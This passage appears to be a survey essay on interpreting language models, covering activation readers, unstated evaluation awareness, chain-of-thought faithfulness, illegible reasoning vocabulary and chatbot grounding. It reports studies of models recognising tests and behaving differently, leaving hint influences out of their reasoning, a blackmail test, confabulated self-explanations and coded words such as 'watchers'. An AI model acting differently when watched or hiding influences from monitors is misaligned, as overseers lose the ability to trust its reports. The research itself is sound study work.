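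*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) checks for this by giving an oracle activations from the same words with different text before them. If the oracle's answers don't change, it is probably just reading the words. For the café, the researcher could take activations from the words "The main complaint was" after two sets of comments, one mostly about the queue and the other mostly about prices.

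Descriptions do sometimes help. Bazzani and Mossing asked a small Qwen model to identify the native language of people who had written essays in English. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the essays. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the essays, did much better than Qwen did with either, so the clues were in the text. The descriptions seem to have brought out information that Qwen had picked up but could not report when asked.

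Explaining behaviour is harder. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested whether interpretability tools help predict the effects of editing a prompt. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30, so the original names had caused most of the errors. They then showed Claude Opus 4.8 many such transcripts and asked whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. Access to an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder didn't improve its predictions.

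The tools' descriptions usually included both the cause and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. NLA descriptions made the causal link explicit for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that mattered. The result is more credible because Karvonen and colleagues include people who developed the oracles and NLAs, and who had no obvious reason to want them to fail. The descriptions may still be true. For example, "The model is thinking about a minimum and a maximum" may be true of Gemma, but a programmer who read it would not know that renaming the inputs would fix the mistake.

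### Unstated awareness of being tested

A safety test is much less informative if the model recognises it as a test and behaves better because of it. Developers usually look for statements like "this seems to be an evaluation" in a model's output, but a model might recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute that illustrate this. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5 per cent of the time, up from 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being tested unprompted only 2.3 per cent of the time, down from 11 per cent.

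Asking a model afterwards whether it knew it was being tested doesn't settle the matter, because the question may prompt it to notice something it had missed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used their NLA to describe the activations at 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript. Another model judged whether each description referred to being tested, and they counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one did. Two of the researchers judged 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judging model on 97 per cent of them.

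This shows that the judge could recognise descriptions of awareness, not that the descriptions were true. Since nobody can observe directly whether the model suspects a test, the researchers changed three things that ought to affect its suspicion:

| Change | Result | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Tests compared with real use | More awareness on most tests than in real use | The tests have a recognisable format |
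| Steering towards or away from the idea of being tested | Awareness rose or fell on all six tests | Steering adds the idea to the activation, so the NLA describes it |
| Rewriting test questions to look more realistic | Awareness was equal or lower on all eleven tests, though some differences were within the noise | Rewriting removes the test format too |

The method flagged 2 of 50 real-use transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Both were conversations about designing tests, so the NLA had apparently picked up the topic. The researchers treated this 4 per cent as a rough noise level. On 10 of 16 tests, the method flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts, and on 7 of those the model never mentioned being tested. It flagged 26 per cent of transcripts from SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems. Anthropic gives a figure of less than 1 per cent for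 ordinary conversations on its website.

In a blackmail test like the one in the previous section, Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested more often than the NLA's descriptions showed awareness of it. Part of the reason is that 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long. But the descriptions didn't show awareness even at tokens right next to the model's own statement that it was being tested. This is the most revealing result because the statement is independent evidence of what the model was representing, which is rarely available.

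### Why the percentages are not degrees of belief

If the liquid in a thermometer with no numbers rises whenever we heat the room, we can use it to tell which of two rooms is warmer, but not whether either is 20 degrees. The three changes provide this kind of evidence about the NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that a score of 20 per cent doesn't mean the model assigns a 20 per cent probability to being tested.

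The scores also depend on an arbitrary choice. Suppose each description has a 0.4 per cent chance of mentioning a test, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n descriptions does so is:

P = 1 − (1 − 0.004)ⁿ

This is about 18 per cent with 50 tokens, 4 per cent with 10, and 33 per cent with 100, even though the model would be the same in all three cases. Real descriptions aren't independent, but the score would still tend to rise with the number of tokens.

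Even the direction of the change doesn't show what the NLA is measuring. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state representing artificial prompts or the format of a benchmark would rise and fall in the same way. On SWE-bench, some descriptions mentioned the benchmark by name, but a model could recognise a benchmark without believing that it is being tested, just as a student can recognise an old exam question while practising at home. To separate recognition from belief, researchers could have a user explain that she is revising for an exam and paste in a standard test question. They could also run a real test with a natural-looking prompt and give the model some other reason for suspicion, such as a leaked email about the test. If the NLA's score followed the format in both cases, it would not be measuring a belief about being tested.

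### Probes and oracles tested against a known label

Donnelly and colleagues tried to create a case where researchers know when a model recognises a test. They trained a Qwen model to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it thought it was being tested, and not to discuss this in its reasoning. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the symbol appeared in 5 per cent of answers normally and in 94 per cent when the system prompt stated that this was an evaluation.

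They then used ten linear probes, 22 measures based on the Jacobian lens, and activation oracles to predict the symbol from activations recorded before the model wrote it. The tools had been built for the original Qwen model, so they could not have learned what the symbol meant. None reliably did better than chance, even though the model relied on fairly obvious cues. The experiment didn't include NLAs.

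The symbol may not be a perfect label, though. It appeared in nearly every answer to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, but in only 0.4 per cent of answers to a set of scenarios about misbehaving AI agents, even when the system prompt stated that they were an evaluation. The symbol's absence is therefore poor evidence that the model was unaware of being evaluated. A tool's output could conflict with the symbol and still be right about the model. This makes the result less damaging to the tools than it first appears, although anyone who wants to use one as a detector still needs to show that it works.

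Oracles also need some way to indicate when they are unsure. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four oracles on models that had learned a secret word. Asking an oracle to rate its own confidence gave no useful information. When it answered freely, the best guide was how often it gave the same answer in twenty attempts, an approach similar to semantic entropy. When the researchers could list the possible words in advance, scoring each candidate worked better still. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that cannot report particular concepts even when they are present in the activation, so a confident "no" may also mean very little.

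### When a decodable state counts as a belief

Even if a tool passed all these tests and everyone agreed that it had found a state that is stronger when the model is being evaluated, it would still be unclear whether the model believes it is being evaluated. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for an internal state to represent belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy means the state should be right about things we would expect the model to know. Scores were higher on tests than in real use, which is some evidence of accuracy. Coherence means the model's beliefs should fit together logically. If a state represents "this is a test" as very likely, it should represent "this is not a test" as unlikely. The three changes didn't test for coherence. A state that only represented the topic of testing would probably fail this requirement, because both sentences are about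 tests.

Uniformity means that belief should take the same form across different subjects. A probe that detects suspicion in chemistry questions but not in the blackmail scenario might be detecting something about chemistry questions. Finally, the model has to use the state. The reward experiment is encouraging because changing the state changed which numbers the model chose. In the earlier experiment on awareness of being tested, removing "fake" and similar words from a model's activations led to some attempts at blackmail, but the removal may only have made it harder for the model to write those words.

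A state can meet some of these conditions and not others. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes models trained on facts about invented people. The models correctly answered more than 80 per cent of open-ended questions about these people, but only about 55 per cent of yes-or-no questions, where guessing would give 50. In two model families, oracles that read the models' activations did better on the yes-or-no questions than the models themselves, so the information was there, but the models could use it for only one kind of question. We would hesitate to say that a person believed Greg lives in Italy if she could answer "Where does Greg live?" but had to guess when asked "Does Greg live in Italy?" It seems better to describe what such a model can do with the information than to insist on deciding whether the model believes it.

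The conditions also leave open whose belief the description reports. In one run of the blackmail test, the NLA's description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The word "me" came from the verbalizer, a modified copy of Claude that learned its style from summaries written by another Claude model. The suspicion might belong to the network or to the assistant it presents, or the network might only be representing how a character in such a story would feel, as it does when it writes a flat-earther's speech. A researcher could put the same scenario in a short story about someone else and see whether the description still contained the suspicion. If it did, she would have less reason to think the model suspected that it was being tested.

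## Reading a model's reasoning text and its explanations of itself

Without a verbalizer, people can still read a model's reasoning text and the explanation a chatbot gives afterwards if asked. Either could be wrong about how the model reached its answer.

Outside readers often see only a rewritten version of the reasoning. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), OpenAI has not published its models' raw reasoning text since 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have adopted the same policy. Most of the experiments in this section use open models, whose full reasoning text anyone can read, or were done by people inside the companies.

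### A step, a report or a justification

Suppose a teacher asks a chatbot which day to take her class to the museum. She mentions the class timetable and says a colleague recommends Wednesday. The chatbot writes, "The museum is closed on Mondays. The class swims on Tuesdays and Thursdays. Fridays are crowded. So Wednesday is best." It then answers, "Wednesday."

We could treat this text as a step in the computation. Each sentence becomes part of the model's input, so the one about swimming may have helped it rule out Tuesday and Thursday. We can test this by editing the text. If we change the swimming days to Wednesday and Thursday and the chatbot then answers "Tuesday", it was using that sentence.

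We could also treat the text as a report of what produced the answer. Perhaps the chatbot recommended Wednesday because the colleague did, and would have done so whatever the timetable said. The text would then be a bad report even if every sentence in it were true. To assess a report, we need independent evidence of what caused the answer, which we can get by changing the teacher's message or the model's activations.

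The teacher probably wants a justification. She can check the museum's notice and her own timetable, then judge whether Wednesday follows from them, without knowing anything about the model. The museum clerk who answers callers from habit could also justify his reply by pointing to the notice, although he had not looked at it that morning.

In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a well-known open problem in mathematics. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI then released a summary of the model's reasoning text, which two experts had rewritten with the help of another model. A mathematician can still judge the argument in that summary, but because the reasoning was summarized and rewritten, the summary is poor evidence of how the model found the proof.

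*State over Tokens* (2025) makes three claims about reasoning text: it is an important part of the process that leads to the answer, people can sometimes read it as a series of logical steps, and it is not a faithful explanation of the computation. These claims are compatible because they concern different uses of the text. The third sets a high standard for faithfulness, since no paragraph could describe billions of calculations. A report can be accurate without being complete. For example, a clerk can accurately say he checked the calendar without describing what his neurons did. Most experiments use a lower standard and test only whether the text mentions one factor known to have changed the answer.

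### Planting a hint

In a hint experiment, the researcher first asks a model a multiple-choice question and records its answer, say B. She then asks the same question again with a hint that points to another option, such as "A professor thinks the answer is C." If the model now answers C, the hint probably caused the change. She then reads the reasoning text to see whether it acknowledges the hint, and calculates:

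faithfulness rate = changed answers whose text acknowledges the hint ÷ all answers that changed to the hinted option

Suppose a researcher adds a hint to 200 questions, the hint changes 50 of the model's answers, and the reasoning text acknowledges the hint in 20 of those 50 cases. The acknowledgment rate is 20/50, or 40 per cent. She leaves out the other 150 questions because she has no evidence that the hint affected those answers.

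Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. For example, they attributed a suggested answer to a supposed expert, or put the answers to the prompt's worked examples in a pattern. The models' answers shifted towards the planted option, but their reasoning text didn't mention what had caused the shift. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested six kinds of hint. When a model used a hint, its reasoning text mentioned it 25 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. The texts that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a longer explanation isn't necessarily more complete.

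*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested twelve open models on 498 questions with the same six kinds of hint, setting the sampling temperature to zero to limit random changes of answer. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training method than on its size. Models acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency less often (35.5 per cent) than hints that invited them to agree with someone (53.9 per cent).

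Rates from different studies are hard to compare because people disagree about what counts as an acknowledgement. For example, a model might write "The professor suggests C, but I'll check," and then argue for C on other grounds, and it is unclear whether this acknowledges the hint's influence. Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that invited agreement, the results of two methods could match barely more often than chance would predict. The gap between 25 and 39 per cent might therefore shrink or grow with another classifier, but the 50-point range among Young's models seems too large for classification alone to explain.

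Studies can also divide the number of explanations that mention a hint by different totals. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tested commercial models on medical questions, adding hints such as "The correct answer is option B", some right and some wrong. It separately measured accuracy, how often answers changed, how often the model chose the hinted option, and the share of all explanations that mentioned the hint. In the example above, suppose 10 of the 150 texts whose answers didn't change also mention the professor. Then 30 of all 200 texts mention the hint, or 15 per cent, but the faithfulness rate is still 40 per cent.

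In a study cited by Young, Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time but helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time. If those figures held for the teacher's chatbot, the lack of any mention of the colleague would be very weak evidence that the colleague's advice had no effect.

The final answer seems to be an even worse report of what influenced the model than the reasoning text. In Young's keyword search, about 87.5 per cent of reasoning texts contained an acknowledgement of the hint, compared with 28.6 per cent of final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence internally and systematically suppress it. A keyword search can't show this, because a text may mention a hint without attributing the answer to it, and people don't usually expect an answer to describe how someone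 arrived at it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) offers a less sinister hypothesis. Because training rewards correct answers, models may learn to use anything helpful in their reasoning and then present the answer without the working.

### Written steps that barely affect the answer

A hint experiment tests whether the text leaves something out. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, tested whether the steps in the text affect the answer at all. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, stopped the model straight after that step, and measured how probable its original final answer still was. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. The True-Thinking Score (TTS) averages the two effects:

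TTS(s) = ½ × ( |P(y | C, s) − P(y | C, s′)| + |P(y | C′, s) − P(y | C′, s′)| )

Here y is the model's original answer, s is the step, and C is the text before it. A prime marks the version with changed numbers. The first difference measures how much the model depends on the step when the text before it is correct, and the second measures how much the step helps when that text is slightly wrong.

Suppose changing a step lowers the probability of the answer from 0.90 to 0.86 when the earlier text is intact, and from 0.30 to 0.10 when it isn't. The score is then ½ × (0.04 + 0.20), or 0.12. Zhao and colleagues treat steps that score 0.005 or less as decorative. On a standard set of maths problems, nearly 60 per cent of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35 per cent for the much larger Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 per cent for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Some of the decorative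 steps were self-checks. In one example, the researchers changed the earlier numbers but left a correct check in place, and the model did not use the check and gave the wrong answer.

One weakness of the test is that it stops the model straight after each step. An early step may do little to make the final answer more probable at that point but still be essential to a later step. This may partly explain why later steps scored higher on average. The researchers also deleted steps, which partly answers this objection. Accuracy mostly held when they removed the lowest-scoring half, but fell quickly when they removed high-scoring steps. They then trained a smaller Nemotron model on the shortened texts. Its accuracy on the maths problems stayed at 88 per cent, while its reasoning fell from 732 tokens to 488. The paper calls this a 66 per cent reduction, but 66 per cent is roughly the share that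 remained.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that people can't fully trust the text as a record of the computation. A low score shows that the model didn't rely on the written step, but the step could still be an accurate report. Similarly, a cashier who adds up a bill in her head and then writes out the addition has recorded what she did, even though changing a figure on the paper wouldn't change the total she remembers. To find out whether a model did the same, a researcher would have to look for the calculation in its activations.

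Other experiments suggest that extra text can help for reasons unrelated to its meaning. Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 study in which strings of dots could work in place of readable reasoning. It also describes a 2025 experiment from Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory, in which replacing correct reasoning texts with wrong or irrelevant ones did not make a model worse at a formal reasoning task. Kambhampati compares such text to words someone mumbles to jog their memory. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) adds the same sequence of irrelevant tokens to every question, so the tokens can't contain information about any particular problem. Where performance improves, the tokens that help most differ between models. If the tokens helped because of their meaning, the same ones should presumably work best across models.

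These results don't show that the content of ordinary reasoning text has no effect on a model's answers. Researchers told Quanta Magazine that negative findings, especially from small open models, may not apply to the latest commercial ones. Some of the evidence in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* also suggests that the content can matter. The edits changed only the numbers in each step and left its length and grammar almost the same, so when an edit changes the answer, the best explanation is that the model was using what the step said.

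### Asking a model to explain itself

An explanation that a model writes after its answer can't have been a step towards that answer, so it can only be a report or a justification. Lindsey and colleagues, who ran the Dallas experiment, also asked Claude Haiku 3.5 to add 36 and 59. Its activations showed one path estimating the rough size of the total and another working out the last digit. When they asked how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the one and adding the tens. This is a good justification of the answer but a false report of how the model found it. The model had presumably learned the explanation from people's descriptions of addition, which don't cover how a neural network adds.

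Some of what models say about themselves is more reliable. Young cites work by Kadavath and colleagues which found that models can predict whether they will answer a question correctly. But this doesn't show that a model can identify the causes of its errors, just as a student can know that she is bad at geometry without knowing what went wrong in a particular proof.

It is hard to test whether a model can report its own states, because researchers usually don't know what those states are. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic addressed this problem by putting a known concept into a model's activations. He first found the pattern for a concept, for example by comparing the activations for a text in capital letters with those for the same text in ordinary type. He then added the pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought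 and what the thought was about. When he added the capital letters pattern, the model replied that it noticed something related to loudness or shouting.

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model said it had noticed something before the injected concept had affected its text, because a model that kept writing about shouting could work out from its own text that something was making it do so. With the best choice of injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials. In control trials with no injection, it almost never claimed to notice anything.

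This is evidence that some reports depend on the internal state they describe, but the ability is unreliable and the setup is highly artificial. Injecting the pattern for loudness also makes a model more likely to write "loud". The model might therefore succeed by vaguely detecting something unusual and being pushed towards the right word, without recognising the thought. We also can't infer from this result that a model's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 would be right one time in five.

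Lindsey also tested what models say about their intentions. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's reply and asked whether it had meant to write that. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activations, the model more often accepted the word as its own and sometimes gave a reason for choosing it. Its claim of intention therefore depended on an earlier internal state as well as on the transcript. But any reason it gave was confabulated, because Lindsey had chosen the word.

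### Reasoning text that people cannot read

All these tests work only if a reader can understand the text. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, sometimes wrote passages that repeatedly used the words "disclaim", "illusions", "vantage" and "marinade" with no obvious meaning.

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) tested fourteen models on graduate-level science questions and had another model rate how hard their reasoning was to read. DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed random words, nonsense phrases and foreign characters into their reasoning before returning to clear English for the answer. Claude's reasoning was noticeably more readable. Harder questions led to less readable reasoning.

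Jose then tested whether QwQ was using the unreadable text. He divided its reasoning into chunks of about 5,000 characters and found the first one whose illegibility rating passed a threshold. He removed that chunk and everything after it, then made the model answer immediately. Accuracy fell by 53 per cent. In the abstract, Jose writes that this suggests the unreadable parts contribute to performance.

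However, Jose had also removed every readable step after the cut. Suppose a model works out the price of a school trip by writing, "Twelve pupils at £3 is £36, vantage vantage, two adults at £5 is £10, marinade, so £46 in total." If we cut the text at the first "vantage", the model loses the adults' tickets and the total, and it may well give a wrong answer even if neither strange word had any function. Jose got similar results with chunks of 500 characters, but smaller chunks don't solve the problem if everything after the cut is still removed. The fall in accuracy shows that the removed text contained something useful, but that could have been the readable steps alone.

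He also made a comparison that avoids this problem, but its evidence is weaker. He took 100 samples for each of 100 questions and checked whether samples with more readable reasoning were correct more often. There was very little correlation overall, although readable text did better on some questions and worse on others. If the strange text had been a better way of thinking, it should have had a clearer advantage.

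Some of the illegible text may not have been typical of the models. In 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated the R1 part of Jose's study in *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, running the model on a different company's servers. Jose's R1 texts had an average illegibility rating of 4.3, and about 20 per cent scored 7 or more. With the new provider, the average was 2.3 and no text scored above 5. The model also gave fewer wrong answers, 28.8 per cent compared with 40.3 per cent. The first provider had probably set the model up badly.

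Jose replied that the new results were convincing and that some of his paper's claims lacked good evidence. He thinks the QwQ results depend less on the provider, but isn't confident. Scholars who edit old manuscripts try to rule out copying errors before they interpret a strange word, and interpreters of reasoning text should do the same.

### What a strange word might be doing

o3's strange vocabulary shows up in OpenAI's own research, so a badly configured server doesn't explain it. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) lists six possible causes, which can operate together. For an interpreter, they mostly amount to four ways of reading a strange word.

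Odd text in a model's reasoning could be shorthand, like "mus. shut Mon" in someone's notes, which a reader can expand into ordinary English. It could be private vocabulary, where a familiar word has a new meaning. It could be filler, which has no meaning but helps the model. 1a3orn suggests that a long run of filler might push an unhelpful line of thought further back in the text, so that the model can try another. It could also be residue from training. When an answer earns a reward, training makes everything the model wrote before it slightly more likely, including words that didn't help. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who wins in red socks and then wears them to every important game.

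Each reading predicts different results from the available tests. The predictions about deletion are largely based on 1a3orn's, and the others follow from the readings themselves.

| Reading | Where the word appears | If we delete it | If we replace it | Over the course of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorthand | Where a longer phrase would make sense | The model loses what the phrase contributed | The full phrase works as well | Phrases get shorter but keep their sense |
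| Private vocabulary | In similar situations, with a steady sense | Accuracy falls sharply if the model relies on it | A correct paraphrase works and an incorrect one doesn't | A new use gradually replaces the ordinary one |
| Filler | In long runs, often after the reasoning gets stuck | Accuracy falls somewhat | Unrelated words may work as well | It spreads if it helps to earn rewards |
| Training residue | Near text that once earned a reward, whatever the topic | Little or no change | Little or no change | It spreads without improving accuracy |

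The tests need controls because deleting words produces text unlike anything the model normally writes, which could lower its accuracy even if the deleted words did nothing. A researcher should delete the same number of ordinary words from other copies of the text and compare the results. She could also train a copy of the model on text with the words removed before testing it, so that such text would be familiar.

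Substitution can also mislead. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* reports that some meaningless tokens help a model more than others, so replacing a word could hurt the model's performance even if the word meant nothing. A paraphrase is a better test than a random substitute. If replacing "watchers" with "the people checking this" doesn't change what the model does next, but replacing it with "the people paying for this" does so in a way that fits the new meaning, the model is probably using the word's meaning.

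Asking the model what the word means is a weaker test. Its answer would be another explanation after the fact, and the model might give the dictionary definition just as it gave the method taught in school for 36 + 59.

### "Watchers", "Redwood" and "marinade"

The best evidence for a private vocabulary comes from *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, by Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI (2026). They compared versions of o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Early versions rarely used "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator". Later versions used them more often, and increasingly to refer to something outside the story in the prompt, such as whoever might be checking or scoring the model's work. The researchers had to read many texts to find these terms, because the terms can look ordinary in any one sentence.

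"Watchers" is easy to interpret because its new sense is close to the old one. In a text that 1a3orn quotes, o3 writes that it wants to "appear plausible to watchers—they might run tests." English speakers can work out that the watchers are people who might check the answer, so the usage is slight jargon rather than a new language.

The word "Redwood" is harder to interpret. The evaluation group METR noticed that GPT-5 sometimes wrongly attributed a test to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The model may have been mistaken about who wrote the test, or it may have been using "Redwood" to mean something like "safety test". Schoen and Nitishinskaya's findings support the second reading. Across five evaluations, the model in their study used "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI", and applied it to nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation.

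Davidson's interpreter faces the same choice between a false belief and an unusual meaning when Karl says "Regen" ("rain") and it doesn't seem to be raining. A researcher could test the two readings by replacing "Redwood" with "some safety group" and seeing what the model writes next. If the model originally went on to mention the real organisation's staff or publications, but stopped doing so after the substitution, it was probably thinking of Redwood Research. If nothing changed, the broader meaning would be more likely.

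Even familiar words can have unclear meanings in these texts. The model sometimes used "reward", "grade" and "score" interchangeably, and in one case called the same situation both an evaluation and a training environment. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found it difficult to answer simple questions such as whether the model thought it was in training. A reader who takes "evaluation" to mean that the model believes it is being evaluated rather than trained may be adding a distinction the model doesn't make.

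"Marinade" seems less likely to have a stable sense. 1a3orn reports that o3 used the word 8,344 times as often as people do when it answered science questions, and 6,943 times as often when it worked on alignment puzzles, where one might expect a reader to check up on the model. 1a3orn argues that if the word were there to hide something, it should be more common in the puzzles. The figures also count against a specialised meaning connected with oversight, like that of "watchers". The word could still be filler or residue, or might even have a very general sense such as "think this over", which would suit any difficult question.

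The same word may need different readings in different places, as "disclaim" does in o3's reasoning text. In some sentences it is roughly an ordinary verb, while in others it appears more than ten times in a run that also includes "vantage" and "escalate". One of these runs ends with "Ok I'm going insane. Let's step back," and the model then returns to its task. 1a3orn's account of filler would predict this, but a single transcript can't show that the run helped. The repetitions could equally be residue that the model eventually stopped producing. An interpreter should classify each use separately, because deleting every "disclaim" would discard uses that may have a meaning along with those that probably don't.

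### What newer models write

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, reports that 0.55 per cent of the tokens in the model's reasoning text were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016 per cent for GPT-5. The evaluation group Apollo Research, which made the measurement, found that the non-Latin words often made sense as substitutes for English ones. Those words would pass the substitution test, and a reader could recover their meaning with a dictionary. But non-Latin words were more frequent when the reasoning had deteriorated into repetitive loops, so some may have been part of the breakdown.

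Other recent models write clear English, but this may be partly because their training rewarded it. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that in some of the training for recent OpenAI models, the models that graded answers could see the reasoning text. Anthropic had made the same mistake with several of its own models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos. A grader that can see the reasoning might favour text that reads well, whether or not it describes what the model did.

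OpenAI looked for signs that this had made the text less informative, and the reviewer at Redwood Research mostly agreed with its analysis. Even so, clear prose from these models is weaker evidence of an accurate report than clear prose from a model whose graders never saw its reasoning. Repeating the hint experiment on versions saved before and after such training would show whether the text acknowledges hints more often or is only easier to read.

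## Interpreting without a shared conversation, community or history

A woman with a sore knee writes to a chatbot, "I've been doing the exercises and taking the tablets for ten days, and it feels much better." The chatbot replies, "You should be fine to stop now." The reply doesn't specify whether she should stop the exercises, the tablets, or both. "Should be fine" could be a prediction that stopping won't hurt her or permission to stop. Clear reasoning text might resolve these ambiguities, but the model may never have written anything about them. If her physiotherapist had said the same words at the end of an appointment, she would probably have understood him, because he would have just watched her do the exercises and neither of them would have mentioned any tablets.

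### What two people share besides words

The patient and the physiotherapist have common ground, which is what the parties to a conversation take for granted and assume the others take for granted too. *AI and World Models* (2026) gives the example of two people who start talking at dawn beside a fire and can already take the dawn and the fire for granted. If one of them says "I think he'll come" and both know that "he" is Fred, they can add to their common ground that the speaker expects Fred. The philosopher Guido Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, follows Robert Stalnaker in describing common ground as information that speakers are entitled to presuppose. Löhr adds that any assertion nobody challenges becomes part of it.

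The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan called the work of building common ground "grounding". (Other researchers use the same word for linking language to things in the world.) Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) explain in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* that a speaker presents something and the listener gives evidence of having understood it, such as an "uh-huh" or a relevant reply. The two carry on once they understand each other well enough for their current purpose. People also try to keep their combined effort low, so a speaker will often say something rough and let the listener ask about it. For example, "you should be fine to stop now" is good enough in a clinic, because the patient can ask, "The tablets too?"

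Her question is a request for repair. *Conversational Grounding* (2024), which follows David Traum's work on dialogue, defines repair as correcting or adding to earlier words in a way that changes how the listener interprets the speaker's communicative intention. The answer "No, just the exercises" would be a repair.

The physiotherapist is also accountable to her for his advice. If the knee gets worse, she can ask him for his reasons, and he may owe her an apology. They belong to a community where both have often heard health professionals say "you should be fine", so she has some idea how cautious he is being.

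| What helps people interpret | With the physiotherapist | With the chatbot's reply | What the reader can supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common ground | The appointment, earlier visits, and what both of them saw | The messages so far, and any notes the service saves | The name of the tablets and the doctor's instructions |
| Repair | Either of them can ask or correct | The chatbot can do both, but may not | A question such as "Stop which?" |
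| A speaker who answers for the words | The physiotherapist | Possibly the company, and possibly nobody | A pharmacist who is willing to confirm the advice |
| A community | Shared habits of speech | Habits learned from many communities' writing | Knowledge of how people around her use the phrase |

### How often chatbots ask

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, measured how often models do this kind of work. They took conversations in which one person was teaching, giving emotional support, or persuading someone to donate to charity. For each of that person's turns, they gave a model the conversation up to that point, had it write the next turn, and compared the result with what the person had said. In one lesson, a student said she was the leader of her class, "like the president or mayor". The teacher asked, "Oh, like a head girl?"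 GPT-3.5 instead wrote that this was great to hear and that being a class leader was a big responsibility.

On average, the model's turns were 77.5 per cent less likely than the human ones to contain a request for clarification, a follow-up question or a simple acknowledgement. Human supporters asked for clarification in only about 3 per cent of their turns, and GPT-3.5 never did. Questions need to come at the right moment, and a general instruction to ask them didn't teach the model when to do so. With that instruction, GPT-3.5 asked the people it was supporting follow-up questions in 42 per cent of its turns, compared with 28 per cent for human supporters, and its questions still matched theirs poorly.

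Preference training seems to be part of the cause. As a small Mistral model received more of it, the model's use of these moves agreed less with people's. In the preference data, 13.8 per cent of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4 per cent of the rejected ones. If a judge sees only one reply at a time, a direct answer can look better than a question, even when the question would have led to a much better answer two turns later.

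A later paper, *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025), used a model to label the turns in logs of conversations that people had chosen to have with ChatGPT and Bing Chat. Users clarified things three times as often as the chatbots did (6 per cent of turns against 2 per cent) and asked about sixteen times as many follow-up questions. In 45 per cent of their turns, the chatbots gave more than the user had asked for, which may include the right answer but leaves the user to find it. Users also had to do most of the work of correcting misunderstandings. They did so in 18 per cent of their turns, compared with 3 per cent in a set of conversations where a person played the assistant, although the tasks in that set were different. In the ChatGPT logs, a turn was more likely to deal with a misunderstanding if the previous turn had done so (30 per cent) than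 at the start of a conversation (12 per cent).

The same paper introduced RIFTS, a test made from 1,740 opening requests. A model scores a point by asking the right kind of question when a request calls for one, or by simply answering when it doesn't. Seven models averaged 23 per cent, below the 33 per cent expected from guessing. They were right on 96 per cent of the requests that needed no question, but on only 2 per cent of those that did.

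That 2 per cent probably understates how well the models did. The researchers chose the requests with a classifier that predicts, from the opening message alone, whether the user will go on to clarify or correct something. The labels reflect what users did after a reply from an older model, not whether a question would have been the best response. "What causes tailbone pain?" counts as a request that needs clarifying, though many people who type it just want an answer. The test is more convincing on requests such as a piece of code with no instructions. When a similar classifier was used to decide when a small Llama model should ask, the model's score rose to 54 per cent. Some of that gain may have come from the two classifiers, which would tend to agree, but it does show that the model could ask questions and mainly could not identify when to.

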